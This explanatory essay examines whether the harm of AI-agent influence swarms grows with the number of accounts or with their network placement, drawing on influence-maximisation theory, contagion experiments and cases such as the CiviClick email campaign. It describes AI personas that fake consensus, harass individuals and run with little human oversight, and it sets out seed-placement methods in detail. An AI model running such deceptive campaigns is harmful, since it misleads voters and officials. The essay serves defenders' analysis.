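# AI-run influence campaigns: does the risk grow with the number of agents or with where they are placed?

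## The question and what is being counted

An influence operation is an organised effort to change what people think or do while hiding who is behind it. Governments, parties and companies ran such operations long before software could write convincing text, and people did most of the work. The best-known example is the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation whose staff posed as Americans on social media around the 2016 US election. They invented the personas, wrote the posts and answered the replies.

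AI agents, meaning programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction, can take over much of that work. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warned about swarms, which are groups of AI agents with lasting identities that coordinate towards a shared goal and adapt as they go.

An operator can make an AI-run influence campaign bigger by adding agents and the accounts they run. (An account is one identity on a platform, and a single agent may run many.) The operator can instead keep the numbers small and choose the places carefully, such as a page that ten thousand people already follow, a private group whose members trust each other, or the inbox of an official who is about to vote. Researchers call this second approach network targeting, which means choosing whom to approach, or where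 to put an agent, by position in a social network.

The answer changes what a defender should watch. If harm rises mainly with the number of agents and accounts, the defender would need to track new registrations, clusters of accounts that act in step, and the computing power that agents use as they run. Capping any of these would roughly cap the harm. If harm rises mainly with placement, a platform could delete 95 of every 100 accounts without reducing the danger, because the five it missed were the ones people listened to. The defender would then need to know which groups have admitted strangers and when a well-known real person has picked up a planted story.

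### Agents, accounts, messages, audiences, effects

Public debate tends to confuse the numbers of agents, accounts, messages, people reached and people influenced. These numbers can differ by factors of thousands.

The numbers of agents, accounts and messages in a campaign can differ. One agent can operate a single account or several hundred, so a platform that removes 500 accounts may have stopped 500 agents or one. Software that writes one post can also write a million, but the number of posts alone doesn't determine their effect. *IO Factory* (2026), a paper on simulating AI-enabled campaigns, points out that the same message can matter differently depending on its source, its path, how often people see it and how much they trust the sender.

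A conventional advertising campaign can deliver many messages and have only a small effect. Simon and Altay's *Don't Panic Yet*, a sceptical review of AI's influence on elections, cites a field experiment that showed 1,711,547 persuadable American voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, or about 1.3 billion ad showings in total. The experimenters found effects on turnout that were small but distinguishable from zero, and much smaller than pundits tend to assume.

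"People reached" can also mean different things. In written testimony to the US Senate in autumn 2017, Facebook's general counsel, Colin Stretch, said that Russian ads had reached about 11.4 million people and that everything the Russian-run Pages had posted, paid or unpaid, had reached 126 million. Quartz's *Four frightening facts Facebook disclosed at the Congressional hearing today* reported the 126 million as the number of people who had seen ads bought by Russian-linked accounts, a big increase on the company's earlier figure of 10 million. Most of that apparent increase came from counting all the posts instead of only the ads. The 126 million were people to whom Facebook had served at least one item at some point in two years, and plenty of them must have scrolled past it.

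Political scientists split persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it, a scheme that goes back to John Zaller's work in 1992. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) criticized most studies of AI persuasion for measuring only acceptance. In these studies, the experimenter pays people to read a message or talk to a chatbot, then asks what they think. Outside the laboratory, someone first has to get people to engage. Chen and colleagues tested this by buying ads on Meta's platforms that offered people a dollar to chat with a political chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw the ad, 73 (under 1%) had a conversation in which they made at least two statements. Chen and colleagues expected this to become easier as more people use chatbots anyway, but a campaign whose agents approach people as strangers still has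 to get their attention.

### An accounting formula

These distinctions fit into one line:

people changed = accounts × real people reached per account × change per person reached × onward spread

A change per person of 0.1% means that, for every 1,000 people reached, one more person ends up with the view or behaviour the campaign wanted than would have without it. Onward spread is a multiplier for what happens after the campaign's own contact, and it equals 1 if nobody passes anything on. If each changed person goes on to change *r* others on average, and each of those changes *r* more, the multiplier is 1 + *r* + *r*² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − *r*) as long as *r* is below 1. With *r* = 0.2, the campaign changes a quarter more people in total than it changes directly, and with *r* = 0.5 it changes twice as many. If *r* is 1 or above, the spread continues until it runs out of people.

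Adding accounts raises the first factor. Targeting raises the second by finding accounts and places with bigger audiences, and the fourth by finding people whose friends will pick up the message. The third depends mostly on the message and on who seems to be sending it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a campaign runs 1,000 accounts, each account reaches 50 different real people, the message changes 0.1% of the people it reaches, and nobody passes it on. The campaign reaches 50,000 people and changes 50. If a rival operator gets the same message into one broadcast slot with 200,000 viewers, it changes 200 people at the same rate. To match that, the first operator needs either 4,000 accounts or 1,000 accounts that each reach 200 people.

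The 0.1% is plausible but too uncertain to rely on. For a political ad that YouTube viewers cannot skip, Chen and colleagues' best guess at the lasting effect was 0.05 percentage points. They took the effect of about 5 points that remained a month after their survey experiment and multiplied it by 1%, because real viewers pay less attention than paid participants. At that rate, a month-long campaign reaching 42 million people would win about 21,000 votes. But 1% was the lowest figure from the 12 experts they consulted, and the median was 14%, which would give 294,000 votes for the same ad and audience. The third factor is therefore uncertain by more than a factor of ten even for a familiar kind of ad. Comparisons between two campaigns are more reliable than totals. If the rate in the illustration were halved, the accounts would change 25 people and the broadcast 100, which is still a ratio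 of one to four.

The formula multiplies accounts by people per account, so it overcounts the total audience when accounts reach the same people, as they often do. Schroeder and colleagues note that in the Internet Research Agency's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content. When audiences overlap that heavily, another hundred accounts may reach almost no new people.

The formula also treats its factors as independent, which is the more interesting weakness. Having ten accounts reach the same person is wasteful if one message works as well as ten, but necessary if people change their minds only after hearing something from several sources. Which of these is true depends on how the message spreads.

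### Networks, seeds and two kinds of spread

Here, a social network is a set of people and the ties between them, such as who talks to or follows whom. A seed is a person or account that gets a message or behaviour first and may pass it on. Centrality measures how well placed someone is. The simplest version counts ties, so a popular teacher scores higher than a recluse. Other versions give higher scores to people who know well-connected people or who are the only link between two groups.

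In simple contagion, one contact can be enough to spread something. News that a bridge is closed spreads this way, because you can learn it from a single neighbour. Sociologists use the term complex contagion for things people adopt only after several of their contacts have. Few people will move to a new messaging app because one friend has, since they would have nobody else to talk to there, but when four or five friends have moved, staying on the old app becomes inconvenient. The number or share of a person's contacts who must adopt first is that person's adoption threshold.

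The difference matters a good deal for an operator with ten seeds to place. Under simple contagion, it makes sense to scatter them, one to a friendship circle, so that each starts its own chain. The operator may gain little by choosing them carefully, since economists have proved that, under certain conditions, a few extra seeds picked at random do about as well as the best possible choice. Under complex contagion with a threshold of two, scattering fails because everyone near a seed hears the message only once, so it doesn't spread. Placing the ten seeds in five pairs, with each pair sharing friends, would at least let the message start spreading.

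When influence depends on reinforcement, the number of accounts and their placement are partly linked, because several accounts have to surround the same person. This takes both more accounts and knowledge of where to put them.

### What the swarm warning says

Schroeder and colleagues, 22 authors from fields including computer science, psychology and network research, define a malicious swarm by five features. Its agents

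1. keep persistent identities and memory;
2. coordinate towards shared objectives while varying tone and content;
3. adapt in real time to engagement, platform cues and human responses;
4. operate with minimal human oversight; and
5. can work across platforms.

Older networks of fake accounts mostly posted the same thing many times, on a schedule, to push it up the platform's rankings. A swarm of AI agents could hold a different conversation in each place and still work toward the same goal.

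The article covers both the number of agents and their placement. Number matters because people judge what is normal partly by what others seem to think, so many apparently independent voices can shift opinion in a way that one fake neighbour cannot, even when no single voice is persuasive. The article calls this synthetic consensus, and the Max Planck Society's summary, *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy*, treats it as the central risk, ahead of false content as such. The article also cites the "wisdom of crowds", the finding that pooled guesses can beat an expert's. Pooling works only if the guesses are independent. A thousand agents run by one operator amount to one guess, and readers who take them for a thousand will give them far too much weight.

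The other half is about placement. Schroeder and colleagues describe agents that map social networks at scale, pick out communities that look vulnerable, and enter them with appeals that fit local beliefs and slang. They suggest that agents meant to stir people into action might do better on the periphery of a network than in prominent positions, because early mobilisation often begins there. A search limited to the most-followed accounts would miss these agents.

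There is some sign that people are building tools for placing agents. In *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, Gary Marcus, one of the 22, points to documents that Vanderbilt University's national security institute released about GoLaxy, a system that combines data harvesting and profiling of individuals with AI personas. Such a design is evidence of intent, but it is little evidence of how many people the personas reached.

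The *Science* paper describes its pathways to harm as conditional, more likely where platforms reward engagement over authenticity and less likely where people retreat to smaller communities or verified news outlets. It acknowledges that researchers found no detectable effect of the 2016 Russian operation on opinions or turnout. But it argues that the operation also had other aims, such as spreading distrust, and that it was limited by cost and speed, which AI could change.

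Simon and Altay doubt that those were the limits that mattered. They argue that mass persuasion is hard for anyone and that audiences overloaded with content are hard to reach, problems that cheaper text does not solve. They also point out that predictions of AI upending the 2024 elections did not come true.

Much of the evidence Simon and Altay cite concerns political advertising and campaign contact, where voters know that a campaign is talking to them. Synthetic consensus is supposed to work differently, through people who seem to be peers with no agenda, so null results for ads are only partial evidence against it. But Simon and Altay also note that the tendency to believe repeated claims disappears when people distrust the source. Fake peers must therefore first gain some trust, which depends on where they are placed.

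The formula does not capture two of the harms on the *Science* list. A network known as "Pravda" has copied pro-Kremlin articles across hundreds of web domains that hardly any human visits. Schroeder and colleagues infer that the articles are meant for the programs that gather text to train language models. An operator may also welcome being caught, because news that fake accounts are everywhere can make people distrust real ones.

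### Mass opinion and a few decision-makers

The formula counts heads, which suits an election. Some decisions belong to a dozen people.

In June 2025 the board of Southern California's air quality regulator voted on a plan to put fees on gas furnaces and water heaters. Such items usually draw only a handful of public comments, but this one drew tens of thousands of emails. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, traces more than 20,000 of them to CiviClick, a company that sells what it calls an AI-powered advocacy platform. Its chief executive said the campaign had contacted over half a million people to get them. The board rejected the plan 7–5. The plan would have passed if two members had switched their votes, so the audience that decided the outcome was twelve people, and persuading two of them mattered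 more than persuading 20,000 residents who had no vote.

Agency insiders thought the emails almost certainly influenced the vote, but the headline's "swayed" is stronger than the evidence supports. The company advertised AI help with writing messages, but it isn't clear what the AI did in this campaign. Agency staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, and five replied. Two had sent a message and three knew nothing about it. These replies justify suspicion, but five are far too few to estimate what share of the 20,000 emails was fake. The board was also under other pressure. A federal prosecutor had threatened to sue over any such rule, and the consultant behind the campaign counted almost 40 local governments among the opponents. The Sierra Club, which had backed the rules, reports in *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) that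 22 state and local officials have since asked for a formal investigation.

A similar tactic failed in Tennessee a year later. Sledge (2026), in *Facing Outraged Residents, Flock Got Help From Group That Uses AI*, reported that a new nonprofit had texted residents of Knox County, asking them to support the licence-plate cameras made by the company Flock and offering AI help with writing to officials. One recipient, Ashley Smith, noticed that the tool would supply text only to people who supported the cameras, so she wrote her own furious email to her elected officials and a local blog. In August the county commission voted to cancel the contract. Nobody knows how much her email contributed. Still, a small audience is evidently not always easy to persuade, and officials who suspect a campaign of faking local support may discount everything it sends.

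The head count misleads most in cases of harassment. Schroeder and colleagues warn that thousands of AI personas could target a single politician, journalist or whistleblower with abuse that adapts to each reply and looks spontaneous. In the formula, a thousand such accounts reach one person and change at most one. But if that person stops reporting or leaves office, everyone who relied on them loses something, even though none of those people saw a message.

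## More seeds or better seeds: what the mathematics shows

The operator's problem was first studied in marketing. In 2001, Pedro Domingos and Matthew Richardson asked which ten people a company should choose if it can give free samples to only ten and hopes they will persuade their friends to buy. *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos, 2003) turned this into the problem computer scientists call influence maximisation: given a network, a rule for how things spread and a budget of *k* seeds, find the *k* people who would set off the largest cascade on average. The cascade is everyone who ends up adopting, including the seeds.

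### Two rules for spread

Kempe and colleagues worked mainly with two rules. In both, a person is either active (has adopted the idea or passed on the message) or inactive, and an active person stays active.

The independent cascade model is the standard picture of simple contagion:

1. The seeds start out active.
2. Each newly active person gets one chance to activate each contact who is still inactive. An attempt succeeds with a set probability, whatever happened in earlier attempts.
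3. Contacts who respond become active at the next step and get their own single chance with each of their contacts.
4. The cascade ends when a step produces nobody new.

If each active friend independently has a 10% chance of activating someone, a person with three active friends becomes active with probability 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

In the linear threshold model, people respond to how many of their contacts have adopted:

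1. Each person gives every contact a weight, and the weights add up to at most 1.
2. A random draw between 0 and 1 sets each person's threshold.
3. At each step, a person becomes active if the weights of the active contacts add up to at least that threshold.
4. The cascade ends when a step changes nobody.

Someone with four equally weighted friends and a threshold of 0.6 adopts once three of them have, while someone with the same friends and a threshold of 0.2 adopts after the first. Thresholds are drawn at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, so each friend who adopts raises the person's chance of having adopted by the same 25 percentage points. The guarantees that Kempe and colleagues proved do not hold for a population in which nobody adopts until at least two friends have.

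### Why each added seed brings less

Write σ(*S*) for the average size of the cascade that a set of seeds *S* sets off. Under both rules σ is submodular. This means that for any set *S*, any larger set *T* that contains *S*, and any person *v* outside both,

σ(*S* ∪ {*v*}) − σ(*S*) ≥ σ(*T* ∪ {*v*}) − σ(*T*).

The left side is what *v* adds to the smaller set, and the right side is what it adds to the larger one. A new seed never adds more to a list than it would have added to a shorter version of that list. Economists call this diminishing returns.

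The proof for the independent cascade model treats each attempt to activate a contact as a flip of a biased coin. The model behaves the same if all the coins are flipped beforehand and the results recorded. A tie is live if its coin came up as a success, and a person becomes active exactly when a chain of live ties leads to them from a seed. Each possible seed therefore has a fixed set of people it would reach, and several seeds together reach everyone in at least one of their sets. If Ana would reach 40 people and Ben 30, with 20 people in both sets, Ben adds 30 as the only seed but only 10 if Ana is already one. Adding other seeds can never cover less of Ben's 30, so his contribution never grows. This holds for every possible record of the coin flips, and therefore for the average reach over all of them, which is σ.

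Kempe and colleagues showed that the linear threshold model gives the same odds if each person instead picks at most one contact at random, with chances equal to the weights, and copies that contact. The argument about overlapping sets therefore also applies to this model.

On average, the thousandth random seed brings in no more new people than the first, but it can bring in almost as many. If each seed sets off a cascade of two or three people in a country of millions, the cascades almost never overlap, so a thousand seeds bring in nearly a thousand times as many people as one.

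### The greedy algorithm

Checking every possible set is hopeless. There are about 3 × 10³³ ways to choose 10 people out of 10,000. Kempe and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly, and most computer scientists believe there isn't one. A simple procedure gets reasonably close:

1. Start with no seeds.
2. For each person in the network, estimate by repeated simulation how many more people would become active if that person joined the seeds.
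3. Add the person with the largest gain.
4. Repeat until there are *k* seeds.

This greedy algorithm always reaches at least 1 − 1/*e* of the best possible cascade, about 63%, less a small allowance for error in the simulations. The proof dates from the 1970s and relies on submodularity. Suppose the best *k* seeds would reach 1,000 people and the greedy list so far reaches 400. Adding all *k* of the best seeds to the list would bring the total to at least 1,000, a gain of at least 600. Because of diminishing returns, seeds add no more together than the sum of what each would add separately, so at least one of them must add 600/*k* or more. The greedy algorithm picks the seed that adds the most, so it gains at least that much. Each round therefore closes at least 1/*k* of the remaining gap, and after *k* rounds at most (1 − 1/*k*)^*k* of the original gap is left, which is always below 1/*e*,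 or about 37%.

The 63% is a minimum. Kempe and colleagues tested how much careful seed selection helps in practice on a network of 10,748 physicists linked by coauthorship. Under the linear threshold rule, the greedy seeds set off cascades about 18% larger than those started by the physicists with the most ties, and over 40% larger than those started by the physicists with the shortest average distance to everyone else. Random seeds did badly. Seeding all of the best-connected physicists is wasteful because many of them work with one another.

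Under the independent cascade rule with a 10% chance per tie, random seeds did much better. One well-chosen seed activated almost a quarter of the network, probably including most of the other hubs. Seeding more hubs added almost nothing, and the cascade stayed at about 2,415 people. Random seeds reached fewer people at first, but beyond 12 seeds they reached more than the hubs did, because some of them landed in places the hubs had missed. *Switchover phenomenon induced by epidemic seeding on geometric networks* (2021) describes the same reversal for diseases. If a disease transmits easily, random starting points can lead to a larger epidemic than starting points in the most tightly connected core.

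### How a few more random seeds catch up

Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi (*Just a Few Seeds More*, *American Economic Review*, 2025) measured the value of knowing the network by the number of extra seeds that an operator choosing at random needs to match one with a perfect map. For the independent cascade model, they found that either a few extra seeds are enough or even the best seeds achieve only limited spread.

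A 2018 draft of the article explains this with a star network, in which one central person knows everybody and the others know only the centre. Suppose each attempt to pass on a message succeeds half the time. Seeding the centre reaches half the people on average. A single random seed is almost certainly not the centre, so it reaches the centre half the time and a quarter of the people on average. With five random seeds, the centre hears from at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%, so the operator reaches almost as many people without knowing who the centre is.

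The general proof again assumes that all the coins are flipped in advance. The live ties then divide the network into clusters, and one seed anywhere in a cluster activates all of it. In large random networks, either one giant cluster holds a fixed share of the population and the rest are tiny, or every cluster is tiny. In the simplest such network, where any two people are equally likely to know each other, the giant cluster exists exactly when each person would pass the message to more than one contact on average.

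Akbarpour and colleagues compared random seeding with the choices of a planner who, unlike any real one, knows in advance which contacts will pass the message on. The planner puts one seed in the giant cluster and the rest in the largest of the tiny clusters, where they add little reach. Random seeding therefore does nearly as well if at least one seed lands in the giant cluster.

Suppose the largest cluster holds 40% of a population of one million. (In the simplest random network, this happens when each person would pass the message to an average of about 1.28 others.) The best seeds then reach about 400,000 people. A random seed has a 60% chance of missing the cluster, so the chance that five random seeds all miss it is 0.6⁵, or about 8%.

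| Random seeds | Chance that at least one hits the giant cluster | People reached on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 160,000 |
| 3 | 78% | 314,000 |
| 5 | 92% | 369,000 |
| 7 | 97% | 389,000 |
| 10 | 99% | 398,000 |

Knowing where to put a single seed multiplies the average audience by 2.5. Knowing where to put seven raises it by 3%.

The theorem covers networks in which some people have far more ties than others, networks in which people mix mostly with their own group, and small-world networks, where most ties are local and a few are long. Even in networks with a few enormous hubs, random seeding catches up with targeted seeding, however small the chance of passing the message on. A hub has so many contacts that a handful of random seeds will probably include some of them.

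The proof does assume that there is only one giant cluster. Suppose a society is split into two halves with no contact between them, and the message can fill a cluster in each half containing 20% of the total population. Two well-placed seeds then reach 40% of the population. Five random seeds reach 27% on average and twelve reach 37%, so random seeding still catches up but needs more seeds.

The simulations in the draft mostly agree with the theory. In a random network of 1,000 people who each pass the message to 1.5 others on average, 7 random seeds reached at least 95% as many people as 5 seeds chosen by an omniscient planner. In a part of Facebook's network with about 4,000 users and a 5% chance of the message passing along each tie, 10 random seeds reached more people than 11 seeds picked for their centrality, because the central users mostly reached the same people. Akbarpour and colleagues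 also ran simulations on richer models that other economists had fitted to field data on microfinance in Indian villages and crop insurance in Chinese ones. In the Indian villages, 8 random seeds reached 159 households, compared with 165 for 5 central seeds, and 11 random seeds reached 169, compared with 175 for 10 central seeds.

### Where the result stops

A seed here is a real person who has already taken up the message and whose contacts pay attention. A fake account that an agent has just registered has no contacts, so it is only a means of winning seeds. If a message changes 0.1% of the people it reaches and each account reaches 50 people, an operator needs about 100 accounts to win five random seeds and 140 to win seven. If accounts are cheap, buying 40 more may be a good substitute for mapping the network, but an operator who has to bribe a broadcaster for each seed may be unable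 to afford two more. Random seeds also substitute least well for central ones when there are few seeds. In the Chinese villages, it took four random seeds to match two central ones.

In the other half of the theorem, where nothing spreads far, "limited" spread means reaching a small share of the population. A small share can still matter, since 20,000 votes out of 40 million is only 0.05% but could decide a close election. Most posts get passed on by very few people, so limited spread is probably usual for an influence campaign, and in that case random seeds need not match good ones. Suppose the chance of passing the message along any one tie is 0.4%, and nearly everyone has 50 contacts. An ordinary seed then activates 0.2 others directly on average and accounts for 1.25 active people in total, counting itself. A rare person with 5,000 contacts activates 20 directly and accounts for 26. It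 takes about 21 ordinary seeds to match that person, and about 210 to match ten such people. Akbarpour and colleagues accept that targeting can do better when spread is slight, although in their simulations the number of extra random seeds needed to match it stayed small outside a narrow range of conditions.

Random seeding works poorly in very uneven networks if influence runs mostly one way. Random seeds catch up in the star because people on the edge can reach the centre as easily as it can reach them, but followers rarely have that much influence over a celebrity. Kempe and colleagues also tried a version of the cascade model in which a person with *d* contacts responds to each of them with probability 1/*d*. Seeding the centre of a star with 1,000 people around the edge then reaches everybody, while six random seeds have only about a 1.2% chance of including or activating the centre.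 Random seeds also did poorly under this rule on the network of physicists. The draft by Akbarpour and colleagues extends the theorem to one-way ties, but only for random networks in which nobody has an exceptional number of them.

Rossman and Fisher (2021) showed that a highly central seed, or hub, beats a random one if the network is the only way to learn of something, a condition they consider implausible. People who could also hear a story on television depend less on whether a hub passes it on.

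This result fails when people have adoption thresholds. If everyone needs two active friends before adopting, a well-placed second seed can add more than the first did, so returns rise instead of falling. Kempe and colleagues proved that with fixed thresholds, no fast method can guarantee any useful fraction of the best possible spread, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. Akbarpour and colleagues acknowledge that random seeding does poorly under thresholds, even with a few extra seeds. In simulations with thresholds, Jackson and Storms's *Behavioral Communities and the Atomic Structure of Networks* (2017) found that a method using the network's structure got about 80% of the best possible spread, against about 50% for random seeds. *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?*, a field experiment in 200 Malawian villages, also gives evidence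 that seed placement matters.

Hsiao and Christakis (2026) argue in *The Influence “Paradox”* that targeting the best-connected people works less well the more a network's ties are concentrated on them, especially for behaviour that people adopt only after a lot of reinforcement. In such a network, most people are tied to the hubs and hardly at all to one another, so someone new to an idea has few friends who share it.

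The theorem also doesn't help an operator who wants to reach particular people. Suppose the targets are the twelve members of a board, and the cluster again holds 40% of the population. If the members are typical citizens, about five of them will be in the cluster. More random seeds will not reach the other seven, because they are outside the cluster and everyone in it has already been reached. The operator has to find those seven, or someone they listen to. The greedy algorithm can handle this case, because Kempe and colleagues showed that σ stays submodular when some people count for more than others, but it needs a map of the network.

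Placement also matters more when there is a deadline. In the Indian village networks, random seeding needed between 3 and 13 extra seeds to match central seeding when only the first one or two steps of the spread counted, but always fewer than 7 when the first four counted. A rumour released the evening before a vote may have time to spread only a few steps.

Stopping a message is harder than spreading it. Persuading the person at the centre of the star not to pass it on stops it completely, while persuading a few random people on the edge hardly ever matters. Akbarpour and colleagues conjecture that random choice could require "vaccinating" a fixed fraction of the whole population in this way to match the best choice. An operator can therefore sometimes spread a message without a map of the network when a defender would need one to stop it. The platform already has that map, so it is well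 placed to be the defender.

### What a map of the network is worth

A map of a social network is worth buying only if it costs less than the extra seeds that would replace it. The 2018 draft cites an estimate that surveying the social networks of 120 Indian villages would cost about $190,000, or almost $1,600 a village, and take more than eight months. In the simulated microfinance villages, eight random seeds did as well as five placed with a map. At those figures, the survey is worth the money only if seeding one more household costs more than about $530.

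*Seeding with Costly Network Information* (Eckles, Esfandiari and colleagues, 2019) shows that a planner can choose seeds well after looking at only part of a network. In one version of the method, the planner seeds one person at a time and records who ends up adopting, for example by handing out traceable coupons that customers pass on. For *k* seeds, roughly *k*² such trials are enough, apart from a factor that grows slowly with the size of the network. The resulting cascade is at least 63% of the best possible one, minus a small fraction ε of the whole population, which is close to the greedy guarantee.

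That subtraction can make the guarantee useless. With a million people and ε at 1%, it takes away 10,000. This hardly matters if the best seeds would reach 300,000, but if they would reach 5,000, the guaranteed reach is below zero. Eckles and colleagues also proved that removing the subtraction requires a number of trials that grows in proportion to the population. So their guarantee is most useful when cascades are large, but Akbarpour and colleagues found that, under the independent cascade model, the map helps least in those cases.

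Friendship nomination takes even less effort. The planner picks people at random, asks each to name a friend, and seeds the friends. Popular people appear on many lists of friends, so the friends have more ties on average than the people who named them. *Friendship paradoxes in networks* (2026), a review, describes a test by Ben Sliman and Kohli on data from about 28.5 million Twitter users. The accounts that random users follow made better seeds than the random users or their followers. *Influence maximization under limited network information* (Ou, Buskens and colleagues, 2022) adds a step. The planner asks 15% of the people to name one friend each, finds out how many ties those friends have, and seeds the ones with the most. In simulations with adoption thresholds on ten real networks of 100 to 7,600 people, this generally did better than random seeding, even when random seeding used twice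 as many seeds.

Other methods don't require data on who is connected to whom. Sadler (2025), in *Seeding a Simple Contagion*, sorts people into broad categories, estimates how many new adopters an average seed in each category would produce, and seeds the category with the highest estimate. *Optimal Interventions on the Linear Threshold Model in Large-Scale Networks* (2026) uses summary statistics of a network to plan interventions, and tests the plan in a simulation on the user network of Epinions, a consumer-review site.

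AI agents could make it cheaper to map a network, since a language model can read public posts and guess who listens to whom. GoLaxy's documents suggest that at least one company has tried to build something similar. Cheaper maps would make little difference for a message that spreads easily, because a few extra seeds do nearly as well as carefully chosen ones. They would help far more with messages that barely spread, behaviour that needs reinforcement, short deadlines and campaigns against particular people. Accounts may become cheaper too, which would leave an operator with less need to choose between more seeds and better ones.

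Cheap maps also contain mistakes. Akbarpour told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2018) that data on who talks to whom always contain some noise. *Non-robustness of diffusion estimates on networks with measurement error* (2024) shows that even a few missing ties can matter a lot. If one of them leads outside the area where a forecaster expects a message to stay, the message reaches a part of the network where nobody has heard it and spreads faster there. Such errors probably do little harm to an operator who only wants to find popular people, because someone with 5,000 ties still looks popular with 50 of them missing. They matter much more to an operator who wants to predict whether a story will reach a certain town.

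State-backed operators seem to have found good positions before they had such tools. In *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026) took accounts that Twitter had linked to state-backed operations, located them in retweet networks, and used them as seeds in the independent cascade model. They then ran the model with the same number of seeds chosen from the most tightly connected users, and again with seeds chosen at random. Random seeds usually did worst. The real accounts did better than the tightly connected users in most of the Iranian campaigns and in Ecuador's, while Russian, Chinese and Thai accounts generally compared less well.

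The campaigns used between 7 and 2,148 accounts, and the number had almost no relation to how well the accounts did against the tightly connected users (a correlation of 0.14, well within what chance would produce). This suggests that the bigger campaigns were not better placed. Di Marco and colleagues always compared equal numbers of seeds, so the result doesn't rule out that more accounts add reach. Their main simulations also assume a 30% chance of passing a message along each tie, which is generous. A retweet tie exists only because someone has already retweeted the account, so a good position in such a network partly reflects past success.

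A separate test on the 2019 UK general election gave a much lower figure. The accounts studied behaved alike, and some may have belonged to genuine activists. Except in the smaller cascades, they directly reached about 10% as many other users as the same number of accounts could have reached from the best positions.

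## When people need to hear it from several sources

A few extra random seeds can match the best ones in simple contagion, but the choice of seeds matters more in complex contagion, where people adopt only after several of their contacts have.

*Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007) gives four reasons why people might wait for more than one source. Some things become more useful as others take them up, like the messaging app. A strange story is easier to believe from several people than from one. An unusual act looks more acceptable once friends have done it. Excitement builds in a crowd. Fake accounts could plausibly make a story more believable or an act more acceptable, since both depend on how many separate people seem to agree. But they can't make an app useful to someone whose real friends don't use it.

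Centola and Macy also distinguished the number of exposures from the number of sources. Someone may need many exposures to catch a cold, but one coughing colleague can supply them all. In a complex contagion, the exposures have to come from different people, so an account that posts the same claim fifty times still counts as one source.

### Twelve people around a clock

In one example, twelve people sit at the hours of a clock face, and each knows the two nearest people on either side. The person at 3 knows those at 1, 2, 4 and 5. Each person adopts a behaviour once two people they know have adopted it.

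If the seeds sit at 1 and 2, the people at 3 and 12 each know both of them and adopt. Then 4 and 11 each have two contacts who have adopted, and adoption spreads around the whole clock. If the seeds sit at 1 and 7, nobody knows both, so nobody else adopts.

The seeds are again at 1 and 2, but two short ties are now replaced by long ones, which connect people with no friends in common. Person 3 loses touch with 5 and meets 8, and person 12 loses touch with 10 and meets 7. The behaviour still reaches 3, 4, 11 and 12, but then it stops, because each of the other six people knows exactly one adopter.

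| Set-up | News (one contact is enough) | Behaviour (two contacts needed) |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds at 1 and 2 | Everyone in 3 steps | Everyone in 5 steps |
| Seeds at 1 and 7 | Everyone in 2 steps | Only the seeds |
| Seeds at 1 and 2, two long ties | Everyone in 2 steps | Stops at 6 people |

The same two long ties that speed up the news stop the behaviour from spreading. The sociologist Mark Granovetter argued in 1973 that ties between acquaintances carry "whatever is to be diffused" further than ties between close friends. Centola and Macy argued that this holds for news but can fail for behaviour.

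In the clock example, a lone seed wins over nobody, and a second seed beside it brings in eleven people. Random seeds do badly here because two seeds set off the cascade only if they are within four places of each other. On a ring of 1,000 people, two random seeds land that close 0.8% of the time. It takes 14 random seeds for about an even chance of a cascade and 27 for a 95% chance. On a ring of a million people, a 95% chance takes about 870 random seeds, while an operator who can choose where to place them needs only two. The operator can do this without a map of the ring by picking two people who know each other.

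Centola and Macy measured how easily a behaviour spreads from one neighbourhood to another by counting the ties in the bridge between them. With a threshold of two, a bridge on a ring needs three ties, two to win over the first person on the far side and one to win over the second, who already knows the first. With a threshold of three, it needs 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. Each bridge on the clock has exactly three ties, so losing one breaks it. If everyone on a larger ring knew ten people, each bridge would have 15 ties, 12 of them spare at a threshold of two, so a few long ties could speed up even a behaviour that needs reinforcement.

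In simulations on a grid of 40,000 people, each person had eight contacts and joined a cascade once two of them had. Cascades almost always succeeded until about a tenth of the ties were random, and then almost always failed. In a network with a few very popular people, the limit was about one tie in a thousand.

They also tested whether influential people could make up for narrow bridges. They picked 5,000 of the 40,000 people at random, made each able to win over all their contacts alone, and weakened everyone else to keep average influence the same. This didn't help, because the contacts they won over were still ordinary people who needed reinforcement to carry the behaviour further. Popular people can also be slow to adopt if they weigh the many contacts who haven't adopted against the few who have. This counts against relying on one well-placed agent, at least when the operator wants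 people to pass on something that needs reinforcement.

### What the experiments found

Centola (2010), in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, tested the theory on 1,528 people recruited from health websites. Each participant was assigned anonymous "health buddies" and received an email whenever one of them registered for a new health forum. In half of the networks, buddies had buddies in common, as on the clock, and in the other half the ties were random. Everyone in a network had the same number of buddies, either six or eight. Centola ran six pairs of networks with 98 to 144 people each, starting each network from one randomly chosen seed participant and running it for three weeks.

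On average, 54% of people in the clustered networks registered, compared with 38% in the random ones, and registrations spread more than four times as fast. A second signal made people significantly more likely to register. A third had a smaller effect, and further signals had no detectable effect, although few people received that many. People who registered after more signals were also more likely to return to the forum. Fewer than 15% ever returned after one signal, compared with over 30% after two and 40% after three.

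Registering for a forum is easy, and Centola expected harder behaviours to need more reinforcement. Participants couldn't talk to their buddies or find out who they were, so the experiment is a fair model of fake accounts, which are also strangers with an avatar, though a poor model of friendship. The result also shows that not everyone needed to hear from two sources. Each network began with one seed, so the first people to follow it had received only one signal. If everyone had needed two, registration would not have spread beyond the seed in any of the twelve networks.

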